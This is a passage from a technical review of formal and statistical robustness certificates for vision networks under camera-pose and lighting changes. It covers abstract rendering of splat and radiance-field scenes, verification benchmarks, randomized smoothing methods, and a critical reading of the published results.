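as long as ‖Δ‖ is below 1. The software widens the bounds by this amount on both sides. For a single number between 0.8 and 1.2 and an expansion around 1, stopping after the square leaves an error of at most 0.2³/0.8, or 0.01.

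In one 2×2 example, the textbook formula gave bounds 1.22 wide, and the series gave bounds 0.70 wide. Random sampling found a spread of 0.66, so the series bounds could not be made much tighter.

### Splats that might change places

The blending formula takes the splats in order of depth, which can change when the camera turns. The obvious approach, sorting the splats and bounding each position in the sorted list separately, can give loose bounds. If a red, a green and a blue splat could each be in front, the upper bound includes all three colors at once, so the pixel's upper bound may be white.

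Abstract rendering does without the sorting. For every pair of splats, an indicator [dⱼ < dᵢ] equals 1 if splat j is nearer than splat i and 0 otherwise, and the formula becomes

p = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ [dⱼ < dᵢ])

For any single pose this gives the same colour as sorting, but for a range of poses it can give much tighter bounds. Li and colleagues take two white splats with opacities 0.8 and 0.5. The second is always one unit behind the first, but the distance to the first is uncertain by one unit either way, so the two depth ranges overlap. Sorting with separate bounds gives a pixel value between 0.6 and 1.2, even though 1 is pure white. The indicator depends only on the difference between the depths, and because that difference is fixed, the result is exactly 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. In a real scene the software would return a narrow range instead of a single value.

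When two splats of different colours swap places, the pixel's colour jumps. A function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant, so DeepG's method would not work on splat scenes without modification. Li and colleagues bound the indicator separately on each side of the swap. They prove that, with these changes, dividing the pose range into small enough pieces makes the bounds as tight as desired.

### Opacity that accumulates

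In a radiance field, the order of the samples is fixed because they lie along one line of sight. The difficulty is that a₁ appears in every term of the blending formula after the first, a₂ in every term after the second, and so on. Bounding each term separately allows the front sample to be nearly clear in one term and nearly opaque in the next.

The remedy is to blend from back to front. Start with p = 0 behind the farthest sample and repeat

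p ← aᵢ cᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) p

for each sample in turn. Each opacity now enters at only one step. Li and colleagues' example has five samples with colours 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and opacities 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, each opacity uncertain by 0.1 either way. Working through it by hand gives these ranges:

| After blending sample | Lowest p | Highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (farthest) | 0 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.560 | 0.730 |
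| 3 | 0.730 | 0.849 |
| 2 | 0.838 | 0.940 |
| 1 (nearest) | 0.827 | 0.926 |

The software's bound is [0.826, 0.926]. Linear bounds on the original formula give [0.780, 1.029], and the upper end is again brighter than white. Li and colleagues also tried 10,000 random sets of opacities and got values from 0.831 to 0.922. This range is slightly narrower than the software's bound because the random search missed the extremes. Some choice of opacities reaches each end of the bound, so in this example it is exact apart from rounding.

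The shortcut requires a fixed depth order, so it always works for radiance fields. It also works for splats when the camera moves without rotating, because every splat's depth changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. When the camera rotates, splats need the indicator formula, which is looser.

### How loose are the pixel bounds?

Li and colleagues measured the average distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colour, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. For comparison, they rendered many images across each range and recorded the extremes, which gives a lower limit on the true spread.

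| Scene | Camera movement | Splats | Radiance field | Sampled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | 5.7° yaw | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Airport | 1.5° roll | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Pine trees | 2 m shift | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 10 m shift | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Garden | 0.5 m shift | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The paper's summary gives an over-approximation error of up to 3%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. For the airport splats, the gap between 0.56 and 0.21 is about 20% of the full scale. The images are also small, at 160 × 160 pixels for the airport and 100 × 100 or less for the others, and each of these runs took 4 to 35 minutes.

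The same method can vary the scene while the camera stays still. Li and colleagues moved two roadside trees, changed their opacity, and shifted the hue of the toy bulldozer. Most of the bounds for these changes also appear loose compared with the sampling results, but the two figures for the bulldozer's hue are close, at 0.17 and 0.14.

### A full circle around an object

In the main classification test, a camera moves in a full circle around a model of an aeroplane, a car or a truck, at a fixed distance and height. The classifier is a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of photographs. These are 32 × 32 pixels, so the rendered images presumably were too.

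Li and colleagues cut the circle into 62,832 intervals for the splat scenes. Each is a ten-thousandth of a radian wide (about 0.0057°), or about 4 mm of camera travel for the aeroplane. The radiance-field runs used 3,142 intervals, each 20 times as wide. An interval counts as correct under sampling if the classifier labels every sampled view in it correctly, and as certified if the proof covers every view in it.

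| Object | Scene model | Correct when sampled | Certified | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Splats | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19.0 hours |
| Car | Splats | 96.3% | 76.7% | 14.7 hours |
| Truck | Splats | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16.1 hours |
| Aeroplane | Radiance field | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car | Radiance field | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 hours |

These percentages are shares of one circle around one object, whereas certified accuracy in the earlier tests was a share of test images. As in those tests, the true share lies between a lower and an upper bound. For the aeroplane splats, the classifier is right throughout at least 74.5% and at most 96.0% of the intervals. If every direction is equally likely, the proof also limits the failure rate on that circle to 25.5%.

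Sampling found a misclassified view in 4.0% of the aeroplane's intervals. Another 21.5%, or about 13,500 intervals, are undecided. In these, the network may make errors between the sampled views, or the bounds may be too loose to prove that it makes none. Loose bounds seem much more likely to explain most of them, because a missed error would have to fit between sampled views inside an interval 0.0057° wide. This could easily happen at the edge of a region where the network fails, but it is unlikely to happen in 13,500 places.

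The looseness also has known causes. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that they bound each pixel independently of its neighbours, so certification again requires the classifier to be correct on speckled images that no camera pose produces. They also don't describe a branch-and-bound step for the classifier. Adding one might certify many more intervals, but the run would take longer.

The truck's gap is wider, at 39.9 percentage points, and the network is also clearly less accurate on trucks. Li and colleagues found that views showing more of the object or its distinctive features, such as the sides of the aeroplane and the car and the front left of the truck, were easier to certify. When the network is barely right about a view, its margin is small, and even slightly loose bounds will prevent certification. The undecided views of the truck may therefore include many that the network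 classifies correctly by a small margin, and these are probably the ones it would misclassify after a slight change in the paintwork or the background.

In a test with an object detector, the camera moved along a line over a range of up to 1.5 m, facing a truck in a radiance field, and the detector had to keep a confident box around the truck. Sampling found no failures in any interval, but the software certified only 71.0% of the intervals. For a network that estimates the camera's position, the gap between the sampled and certified rates ranges from 5 to 29 percentage points.

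All of these proofs concern the rendered scene, and Li and colleagues state that their analysis assumes an accurate reconstruction of the real one.

### The cost of a second dimension

The circle varies a single number. The aeroplane run took 1,140.5 minutes for 62,832 intervals, or about 1.09 seconds each. If the camera could also pitch, the software would have to divide the pitch range into cells and check each cell with each interval of the circle. With 100 pitch cells, that makes 6.3 million combinations, which would take 79 days at the same rate.

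Even that would cover only 0.57° of pitch if the 100 cells were as narrow as the intervals of the circle. With 100 cells for each of five further pose parameters, the run would take about 22 million years.

These estimates are rough. The combinations are independent, so 100 processors could finish the 79-day job in 19 hours. Software could also start with wide cells and split only those where the proof fails, which would save a lot of time in easy regions. But a cell with two uncertain numbers usually has looser bounds than a cell with one, so it may have to be narrower. More processors make two dimensions feasible, and perhaps three over small ranges, but computing time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) covers all six pose numbers, but for a different problem, estimating a camera's pose.

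### MetaRoom and its tiny ranges

The verification competition includes MetaRoom, a benchmark based on scanned rooms. It comes from the team that developed camera-motion smoothing, a statistical method. Its networks sort images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes of indoor object. The scene model is a dense point cloud, a set of coloured points in space that the team projects onto the image plane. The camera either moves along one axis or rotates about another.

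Kaulen and colleagues give typical ranges of ±0.00001 m (a hundredth of a millimetre) and ±0.00025°. Covering a one-degree turn would take 2,000 of these angular ranges. The proposers projected the views beforehand and gave the entrants only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so the verifiers did not have to handle the geometry.

Six tools attempted the 100 problems in 2025:

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
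|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| CORA | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| NNV | 93 | 2 | 5 |
| nnenum | 50 | 1 | 49 |

PyRAT's perfect score depends on the scoring rule for counterexamples. Under the organisers' looser rule, two of its 97 proofs counted as wrong, and it fell from first place to fifth.

The success rates are high mostly because the camera moves so little. Few pixels change much when it moves a hundredth of a millimetre, so the box around the images stays small. The results show that current verifiers can handle networks of this size, with up to 7.4 million parameters, when given tight pixel bounds. They are little evidence of how a robot's classifier would perform if its camera mount shifted by a millimetre, which is 100 times as far. Some of the counterexamples may also be images that no pose produces.

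### Learned cameras

A scene model can also be a neural network trained to generate the camera's image from a few numbers. The verifier can then treat this generator and the network under test as one larger network whose only inputs are those numbers. A benchmark in the same competition does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway. The four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges directly, and every pixel remains a function of the same four numbers.

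According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), the latent numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows what range to allow. A wide range then produces far more images than the real camera would. The paper's generator computes the image from the physical state alone. Wide cells still lead to loose bounds on the steering. Some state variables affect the image much more than others, so the software uses the bounds on the controller's actions to help split the cells.

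This makes the proof easier but the scene model harder to inspect. People can examine the geometry of a splat scene, while a generator may draw a plausible taxiway with the centre line slightly out of place. In *Seeing is Believing*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues avoid drawing images altogether. They learn a map from image features to a few numbers that a controller needs, and bound the map's error.

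### Robots that act on what they see

A visuomotor policy is a network that turns camera images into robot movements. Because it has no label to keep constant, the aim is to limit how much the movements change when the camera's pose changes. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* studies a simulated robot arm that has to put a bowl in a drawer and close the drawer. One fixed camera may be off by up to 1° in each of its three rotation angles and 1 mm in each of its three position coordinates, all at the same time.

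Propagating bounds from the camera through the whole policy was too slow and gave bounds that were too loose, so the team started the proof partway through the network. They left the image-processing part unchanged. It turns two camera views into 1,024 numbers, which another layer compresses to 32. The team moved the camera at random for 180 recorded situations, measured how much the 32 numbers changed, and chose a box wide enough to hold about 95% of those changes. They then propagated the box through the rest of the policy, a much smaller network, and trained that network to keep the range of movements it could output narrow.

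Only the second half of this argument is a proof. The first half relies on measurement, and in later tests the share of runs in which the 32 numbers stayed inside the box varied from 76% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The paper's final guarantee is therefore statistical. The team drew one random camera pose for each of 200 starting situations, recorded the largest change in the commanded movement each time, and took the second-largest of the 200 results as its limit. For a new situation with a new random pose, the change stays within such a limit with probability at least 99%.

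A policy that hardly moves would do well on this measure, so the team required a task success rate of at least 85%. Ordinary training gave a median limit of 0.191 in the policy's own movement units, and training on the box reduced it to 0.111. Training against the worst point an attack could find in the box gave 0.138, but one of its three runs fell below the required success rate.

The proved bounds remain loose. After training on the box, the proved range of movements was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change an attack could find in the same box. For the other training methods, the factor was above 500. The bounds seem more useful here as a training signal than as a guarantee about the robot.

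According to the paper, an end-to-end guarantee would need a deterministic map from the set of camera poses to the box. Abstract rendering provides the first part of this map, from poses to pixels. The pixel bounds would then have to pass through the large image-processing network, a step the team avoided because the bounds became too loose.

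## Statistical certificates from randomly varied camera poses

Random smoothing avoids the loose bounds that arise in large networks because it doesn't analyze the network's internals. It runs the network on many randomly varied inputs, counts the labels, and derives a guarantee from the counts. However, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to a new classifier that outputs the original network's most common label across such inputs, rather than to the original network.

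### The smoothing theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the theorem that the camera methods build on. Start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and an image x. Add random noise ε to x, drawing each pixel's noise independently from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

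g(x) = the label c with the largest Pr[ f(x + ε) = c ]

Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every image closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Distance is measured by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, a common simplification is R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

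The proof is based on the worst base classifier that fits the counts. Suppose that only the yaw angle varies, σ is 2°, and f is right at 90% of the random angles around 0°. The wrong 10% could be anywhere, but a turn to the right does the most damage if they all lie to the right of a single boundary. For 10% of the bell curve to lie beyond it, the boundary has to be at σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 2° × 1.28 = 2.56°. Turning the camera slides the bell curve towards the boundary, and g keeps its label until half of the curve has crossed, after a turn of 2.56°. With any other arrangement of the errors, the camera can turn at least as far before the label changes.

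When more than one number varies, the worst boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the change. The radius R is the largest that the counts can guarantee, because a classifier with this boundary fits the counts and its smoothed version fails just beyond R.

The theorem holds for any f, so it works for networks of any size. In 2019 it gave a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. No other certification method worked at that scale at the time.

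### What 1,000 samples can show

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from samples. Suppose that σ is 0.1, the software draws 1,000 samples, and all of them get the same label. The true p_A may still be slightly below 1. If it were p, the chance of 1,000 matching labels would be p¹⁰⁰⁰. With a permitted error probability of 0.001, the lower bound is the p at which this chance is exactly 0.001:

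p = 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993

Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 2.46, so the radius is about 0.246. The table compares this with two other outcomes at the same σ and error probability.

| Samples | Matching labels | Lower bound on p_A | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.246 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.32 |

Even a perfect classifier can't get a certified radius above 0.246 from 1,000 samples, and using ten times as many samples raises this limit by only 30%. A larger σ raises the limit in proportion, but the base classifier then has to classify much more varied inputs.

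### From noisy pixels to a shaking camera

A ball in pixel space is as poor a model of camera motion here as in the earlier proofs. Shifting a 100-pixel-long edge between black and white by one pixel changes the image by an L2 distance of 10, which is 20 times the radius in the ImageNet result.

The remedy is to add the noise to the camera pose. Because the theorem makes no assumptions about the function it smooths, the renderer and the classifier together can serve as one function of the pose κ:

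g(κ) = the most common label of f(I(κ + ε))

Here ε is a random change of pose, so σ and R are in degrees or centimetres. The certificate covers every pose within R of κ.

This argument requires changes to add up exactly, but they do not when software transforms a single photograph. Rotating a photograph by 10° and then by 5° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it by 15°, because each step interpolates and rounds. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) bounded this interpolation error to obtain certificates for rotation angles and shifts. *TSS* (2020) extended the approach to ImageNet for a set of transformations that includes brightness and contrast, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. Using a scene model avoids this error because the software renders each view directly from the model.

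### Camera-motion smoothing

*Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for certifying a classifier against camera movement in this way. The paper's MetaRoom data set, the source of the competition benchmark, shows each object on a small table in a simulated empty room three metres square. The method needs a point cloud of the whole room, with points 2.5 mm apart.

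Rotations raise a further difficulty, because a yaw followed by a pitch leaves the camera in a different orientation from the same pitch followed by the same yaw. The team's main theorem therefore allows three translations and a rotation by an angle θ about one fixed axis. The label stays the same whenever

√( (θ/σ_θ)² + (t_x/σ_x)² + (t_y/σ_y)² + (t_z/σ_z)² ) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The experiments vary one of these numbers at a time. For each of 120 test images, the software rendered 1,000 random views and computed certificates at 99% confidence. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on randomly moved views. "After search" is the share of images still classified correctly after a search of 100 poses per image.

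| Camera movement | Range | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, after search | Original, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and back | ±10 cm | 81.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 70.8% | 80.0% | 63.3% |
| Vertical | ±5 cm | 89.2% | 90.8% | 84.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 88.3% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 86.7% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 96.7% | 98.3% | 93.3% |

For the smoothed classifier, the lower and upper bounds are one to nine percentage points apart, a narrower gap than in most of the earlier proofs. The ranges for forward movement and yaw are also 10,000 times as wide as the typical MetaRoom ranges that Kaulen and colleagues list for the verification competition.

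In each row, σ equals the limit of the range, for example 10 cm for forward movement. To certify the full range, Φ⁻¹(p_A) must exceed 1, so the network must be right on at least 84% of the random views. Training on randomly moved views raises the certified share for sideways movement from 50.8% to 70.8%.

The test is easy in other respects. Training and test views differ by at least 15° in some angle, but they show the same 20 objects in an almost empty room.

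### Noise on the pixels and steps along the path

Camera-motion smoothing needs a new rendering for every random pose. A year later, much the same team proposed a method that needs less computation. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) returns to adding noise to the pixels and covers the camera movement with a series of closely spaced views. The method works in three steps.

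1. Render the scene at evenly spaced poses along the movement.
2. Use the original smoothing theorem to find a pixel-space ball around each rendering in which the label stays the same.
3. Check that these balls also contain every picture between two neighbouring poses.

The third step relies on how a point cloud turns into a picture. Each pixel takes the colour of the nearest point that lands on it and keeps that colour until another point takes over. If the poses are close enough together, every pixel of an in-between picture matches one of the two neighbouring renderings. Let d be the L2 distance between those renderings. The squared distances from the in-between picture to the two of them then add up to d², so the closer one is at most d/√2 away. The condition for a certificate is that, for the largest d along the path and the least favourable p_A and p_B,

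d/√2 < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The basic version needs the whole point cloud to work out how close the poses must be. Another version needs only the points visible in a single frame, such as one from a depth camera, but it assumes that no hidden surface comes into view in front of a known one.

For forward and backward movement of up to 10 mm, the method needed about 3,500 renderings, the single-frame version 5,900, and camera-motion smoothing 10,000. The "approximately 80% certified accuracy" in the abstract is relative to camera-motion smoothing, which certified 49.1% of the test images while the method certified 39.2%. At 20 mm, the method certified 30.0% and camera-motion smoothing 47.5%.

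Those results also depend on a separate denoising network that first cleans each noisy picture. Without it, the method certified 22.3% at 10 mm and 14.2% at 10 cm, where camera-motion smoothing reached 81.7% in 2022. For yaw, it certified about 14% at ±0.25° and 10% at ±0.5°.

Much of the loss comes from the pixel noise. Neighbouring renderings differ along every edge in the room, so σ has to be large, and the default of 0.5 is half the full brightness range. The method certified no images for sideways movement of up to 5 mm when σ was 0.25. Raising σ to 0.75 made the network recognise fewer objects, and the certified share also fell. The 49.1% for camera-motion smoothing is probably low because the comparison used base classifiers trained for pixel noise.

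### Radiance fields and a radius in degrees

ViewRS is a smoothing method for much larger changes of view. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) fitted a radiance field to each object, using photographs or renderings from all around it, then smoothed over all six pose numbers at once. They used the settings of the worked example (σ = 0.1, 1,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001). The 100 test objects, which were not used in training, come from 100 ImageNet categories.

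| Network | Certified before viewpoint training | Certified after | Mean radius before | Mean radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41% | 77% | 0.105 | 0.150 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78% | 94% | 0.167 | 0.201 |
| Swin-B | 85% | 90% | 0.184 | 0.193 |

Viewpoint training adds views that a search has found to cause errors. The transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, a newer type of network, started from a much higher level, so they had less room to improve before reaching the ceiling of 0.246.

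A radius of 0.1 is hard to interpret until it is converted to degrees. Each pose parameter appears to be scaled so that 1 stands for half of its permitted range. The rotation ψ runs from −180° to 180°, φ from 20° to 160°, and θ from −30° to 30°, so a radius of 0.1 would be 18° in ψ, 7° in φ or 3° in θ. Ruan and colleagues list 3° first and 18° second, which seems to be a mistake because it doesn't match their own order of parameters and ranges. If this interpretation is right, viewpoint training raised ResNet-50's mean radius from 19° to 27° in ψ, from about 7° to 10.5° in φ, and from about 3° to 4.5° in θ.

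These figures are alternatives. The L2 norm limits the sum of the squares:

(Δψ/180°)² + (Δφ/70°)² + (Δθ/30°)² + three similar terms for position < R²

If ψ changes by its full 18°, the certificate allows no change in the other five numbers. If all six change by the same fraction of their limits, that fraction can be at most 1/√6, or 41%, which allows 7.3° in ψ, 2.9° in φ and 1.2° in θ. The certified ball fills only 8% of the six-dimensional box defined by the separate limits.

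The 77% can't be read as "robust to 27°" either, because the results give no radius for the certified accuracy. The average radii are also hard to interpret. If they counted uncertified objects as zero, the 41% of objects with a certificate would need a mean radius of 0.105/0.41 = 0.256, which is above the ceiling. The mean probably leaves those objects out or includes objects with a stable but wrong label. The improvement after training is convincing across all eight networks tested, but the absolute radii deserve some caution.

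### The certificate belongs to the vote

These guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. In every row of the MetaRoom table, g's certified accuracy is higher than f's accuracy after the search. For sideways movement, 85 of the 120 images have a certificate for g, but f stays correct throughout the search on only 76. At least nine images therefore have both a certificate for g and a known error by f.

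This can happen with the stop-sign classifier that fails between 3.00° and 3.01° of yaw. With σ at 2.5°, less than 0.2% of the random poses fall in that interval, so the errors there don't change g's majority vote, though f still misclassifies the sign at those angles.

One answer is to deploy g instead of f. In the camera-motion experiments, the accuracies of the smoothed and original ResNet-50 on unmoved views were within three percentage points of each other, and the smoothed one was more often the more accurate. However, g needs many passes through the network for each prediction.

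The theorem also concerns exact probabilities, whereas a deployed g relies on a finite vote. Suppose that p_A is 0.9 and the camera has moved 90% of the way to the edge of the certified radius. In the worst case, the right label has only 55% of the probability. A vote over 1,000 views would still almost always choose it, but a vote over ten would choose a wrong label about a quarter of the time. A certificate computed from 1,000 samples therefore does not describe a system that votes over ten well.

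### Where do the nearby views come from?

The vote is also hard to take in practice, because a smoothed classifier needs pictures from random poses around the current one, and a deployed camera usually has only the frame it has just taken. In the simulated room, the software can render the missing views from its existing model of the room and the object. A robot with such a model would often have easier ways to identify the object.

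In 2022 Hu and colleagues acknowledged that the point cloud may be hard to obtain and that the method takes a lot of computation. They also tried the vote on a real robot arm with a hand-mounted camera, using ten samples per prediction, six objects and movements of up to 1.25 cm or 2.5°. Smoothing raised accuracy under movement by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the axis. They did not compute certificates for the arm. A robot arm can move its camera to nearby poses to take more images, which a car travelling at speed cannot go back to do.

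Pixel-wise smoothing is the team's stronger reply. At prediction time it needs only the current frame and computer-generated pixel noise, and all its rendering can be done in advance. This advantage seems more important than the saving in renderings that the paper emphasises. However, its certified accuracy is much lower. Hu and colleagues also list two limitations, the lack of real-world validation and the difference between their renderer and a real camera.

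Newer software can generate nearby views from the camera's own images. To improve performance under small camera shifts, *GS-VLA* (2026) predicts Gaussian splats from a robot's camera images and re-renders the scene from close to the training pose, so that an unchanged robot policy receives a familiar view. A smoothed classifier could vote over such views, but the theorem would not automatically apply, because it compares votes at two poses that draw on the same function I. If software builds a new scene model from each frame, I changes slightly whenever the camera moves, which brings back the problem Fischer and colleagues faced with single photographs. A certificate would need a bound on the difference between those models.

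### Small risks add up

The error probability applies to each certificate separately, so a test set that produces many certificates may include false ones. At 99% confidence, the 120 certificates for one camera movement could include up to 1.2 false ones on average. If the errors were independent and each as likely as permitted, the chance of at least one would be 70%. For ViewRS, with 100 objects and an error probability of 0.001, the average would be 0.1 false certificates and the chance of at least one about 10%. Certifying 30 camera frames a second at that error probability could produce up to 108 false certificates an hour on average.

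These are upper limits, and the real numbers are probably much lower, because an unlucky sample makes a certificate false only if it overstates p_A enough for the certified range to include a pose at which g changes its label.

To be 99% confident in all 120 certificates together, the software can divide the error probability allowed for each certificate by 120. With 1,000 samples, this correction lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 2.6σ to about 2.35σ.

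*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper by Hu, Liu and Zhao, argues that probabilistic guarantees are not enough for safety-critical uses because they can produce false certificates. It instead proposes deterministic verification of robustness to the same kind of camera movement. Durand and colleagues also call statistical guarantees weaker than formal ones. They are weaker, but the user can choose the probability of error. The need for nearby views seems a more serious obstacle, and the deterministic results on MetaRoom cover movements far too small to replace a certificate for 10 cm.

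### Random poses without a vote

The 2026 robot-arm study, *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, uses a different statistical method, conformal calibration, which sets a limit on the arm's movements by ranking the results of random trials. The limit applies directly to the policy that runs on the robot, and at run time the robot needs only its ordinary cameras. On 100 further starting situations, the movements stayed within the 99% limit in 99 to 100% of cases.

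However, the limit holds for a randomly drawn pose, not for the worst one. Poses at which all six offsets are above 0.08 degrees or millimetres make up 0.95% of the box of permitted poses, so the 99% guarantee could still hold even if the policy exceeded its limit at every one of them.

Smoothing could rule out such a bad corner for a classifier, but only with difficulty. A ball that contains the whole box needs a radius of √6 (about 2.45) times the box's half-width. With 1,000 samples and an error probability of 0.001, the largest radius that smoothing can certify is 2.46σ. The noise's standard deviation σ would therefore have to be about equal to the box's half-width, and all 1,000 samples would have to receive the same label.

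## Certificates for changes of lighting

Changing the lighting doesn't move the objects in an image, so a proof about lighting doesn't have to handle parallax or parts of the scene missing from the original image. Still, most published lighting certificates cover only simple arithmetic on pixel values.

### Lighting as a formula

The usual formulas act on each pixel value x, again between 0 and 1, and have one parameter each:

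- Brightness adds a constant: x + b
- Contrast multiplies by one: c · x
- Gamma takes a power: x^γ

With γ = 2, for example, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.25, while black and white stay as they are.

Changes of lighting can cause an ordinary classifier to make many errors. In *TSS*, an ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 18.4% after a search over brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction.

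*TSS* certifies a smoothed classifier, which votes over randomly brightened and darkened copies of the picture. The smoothing theorem carries over because brightness is resolvable: two changes in a row always equal a single change of the same kind. In symbols, if φ(x, α) is picture x after a change of size α, then

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, δ)

where δ depends smoothly on α and β but not on the picture. For brightness, δ is simply α + β. Two contrast factors multiply, and so do two gamma exponents, which means that their logarithms add. The theorem therefore applies to b, ln c and ln γ. If the random brightness shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3, a certificate for ±0.4 requires the network to be right on at least 91% of them. For contrast, a certificate that reaches down to c = 0.6 also reaches up to 1/0.6, or 1.67.

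Rotating a photograph is not resolvable, because interpolation introduces error. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) handles such changes by training a second network to imitate them. It adds noise inside that network and shrinks the certified radius to allow for imperfect imitation. The paper applies this method to several kinds of blur, pixelation, rotation and scaling, but not to relighting a scene.

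*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) instead bounds how fast the vote can change as the parameters change. It covers any resolvable change, including several at once. The paper compares it with *TSS*, GSmooth and an earlier method by Muravev and Petiushko on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table gives certified accuracy for single changes.

| Change | Range | General Lipschitz | *TSS* | GSmooth | Muravev and Petiushko |
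|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | b from −0.4 to 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% | – |
| Contrast | c from 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% | 68% |
| Gamma | γ from 1 to 2 | 66% | – | – | 54% |
| Gamma | γ from 0.5 to 1 | 66% | – | – | 61% |

One percentage point is five photographs, so the differences for brightness and contrast may be due to chance. The gains for gamma are larger. However, Korzh and colleagues estimate their bounds numerically from samples. They found the resulting errors small, but the stated error probability of 0.001 covers only the vote count, not these errors. Their guarantees are therefore slightly weaker than those in *TSS*, whose bounds for brightness come from an exact formula.

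Certificates for brightness changes have little room to improve. In its own test, *TSS* certified 70.0% of 500 ImageNet photographs for shifts of up to 0.4, and 70.4% survived the strongest search, so the lower and upper bounds differ by only two photographs.

A short literature search found no new certificate for these formulas from 2025 or 2026. Recent papers seem to treat the problem as largely settled. Brückner and Lomuscio, for example, list brightness, contrast, hue and saturation among the changes that verifiers could already handle, then turn to blur.

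The formulas are flawed even as arithmetic because they ignore the upper limit on pixel values. A sky pixel of 0.8 brightened by 0.4 becomes 1.2, but a photograph can't store values above 1. If the software clips the value to 1 and then darkens the picture by 0.4, the pixel ends at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Brightness with clipping is therefore not resolvable, so the simple theorem covers only the unclipped version.

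### What the formulas leave out

If a post is 1 m in front of a white wall and a lamp is 3 m from the wall, moving the lamp 10 cm to the left moves the post's shadow 5 cm to the right. Two pixels of the wall that both had the value 0.8 may then have the values 0.8 and 0.2, because the shadow has reached one of them. The formulas for brightness, contrast and gamma always give equal pixels equal new values, so no combination of them can produce this picture.

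A glossy red ball next to the wall adds two effects that can't be computed from a pixel's old value alone. The ball's small highlight slides across its surface when the lamp moves, and the ball reflects red light onto the wall, tinting the nearby part pink.

Coloured light is a partial exception. An orange lamp darkens blue objects more than red ones, and a separate multiplier for each colour channel can approximate this if the same light reaches the whole scene. Outdoors, the light often varies across the scene, because sunlit ground receives yellowish sunlight while shadows receive mostly blue light from the sky.

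Some recent training methods use rendered light for this reason. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) rendered views from 102,197 camera positions in a simulated house, each under a default light and nine others. It also made a data set with pixel formulas, which take less computation than rendering. The networks learned to represent the lighting instead of discarding it, which improved object recognition on ordinary photographs. These results are evidence about training, and the method provides no certificate.

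### Brightness that varies across the picture

Verifiers have gone one step beyond a single brightness value. A bias field is a smooth pattern of multipliers across a picture. The term comes from medical imaging, where scans are often brighter on one side, but ordinary photographs also have uneven illumination and dark corners. If φ₁ to φ₁₆ are fixed smooth patterns, the new value of the pixel at (u, v) is

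x(u, v) · (θ₁φ₁(u, v) + … + θ₁₆φ₁₆(u, v))

The picture x and the patterns are known, so every new pixel is a linear function of the 16 numbers θ. As with camera shake, this calculation can be an extra layer in front of the classifier, so the verifier works with 16 inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

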